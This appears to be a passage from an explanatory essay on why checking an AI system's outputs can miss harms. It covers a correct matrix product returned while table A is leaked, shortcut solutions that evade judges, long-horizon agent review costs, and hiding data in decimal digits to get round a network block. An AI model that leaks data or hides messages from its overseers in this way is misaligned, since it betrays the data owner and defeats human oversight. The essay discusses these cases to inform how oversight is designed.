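Suppose the system in Freivalds' example returns the correct product and also sends a copy of table A to a competitor. The overseer's check passes because C is correct. The harm comes from an action the system never submitted to her, so more rounds of checking would not reveal it.

Freivalds' check works because "C is the product of A and B" defines exactly what counts as correct, and because C contains everything needed to test that. In other tasks, the specification may leave out part of what people wanted. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) describes AI solutions to science problems that reach the right answer by a shortcut, such as repeatedly halving a range to find a number, without doing the analysis the problem was meant to test. Each step is correct, so a search for wrong steps finds nothing. AI judges can look for the shortcut itself, but they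 tend to miss it on problems too hard for them.

An output may also do harm only through its later effects. A chemist can confirm that a system's recipe produces the pesticide she asked for, but she can't tell from the recipe whether the pesticide will kill bees in five years. Checking the output spares her from modelling the system, but to predict harms like this one she must still model the world in which people will use the pesticide. Modelling the world was also the harder part of Dalrymple and colleagues' proposal for guaranteed safety. Debaters could point out the danger to bees, but only if one of them knew about it and the judge could tell who was right.

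These difficulties grow when a system acts for hours instead of answering one question. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) lists ways that long runs go wrong. For example, one error can influence several later steps, and restoring the system to an earlier state does not undo what it has already done in the outside world. Somebody who reviews only the final report may miss both problems. Reviewing every step takes a lot of work, and systems with similar accuracy can need quite different amounts of review. The paper cites a test in which two systems differed by only 0.3 points in accuracy when they worked alone. To make both reliable 76 per cent of the time, people had to review 39.2 per cent of one system's work and 29.6 per cent of the other's.

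An overseer can make her checks cover more of a system's behaviour by blocking every action that bypasses them. If the machine that multiplies the tables has no network connection, the system can't email table A to anyone. But the system still returns a million numbers. If the company needs the product only to the nearest whole number and accepts small rounding errors, the system could hide parts of A in the digits after the decimal point, and whoever receives C would also receive those parts of A.
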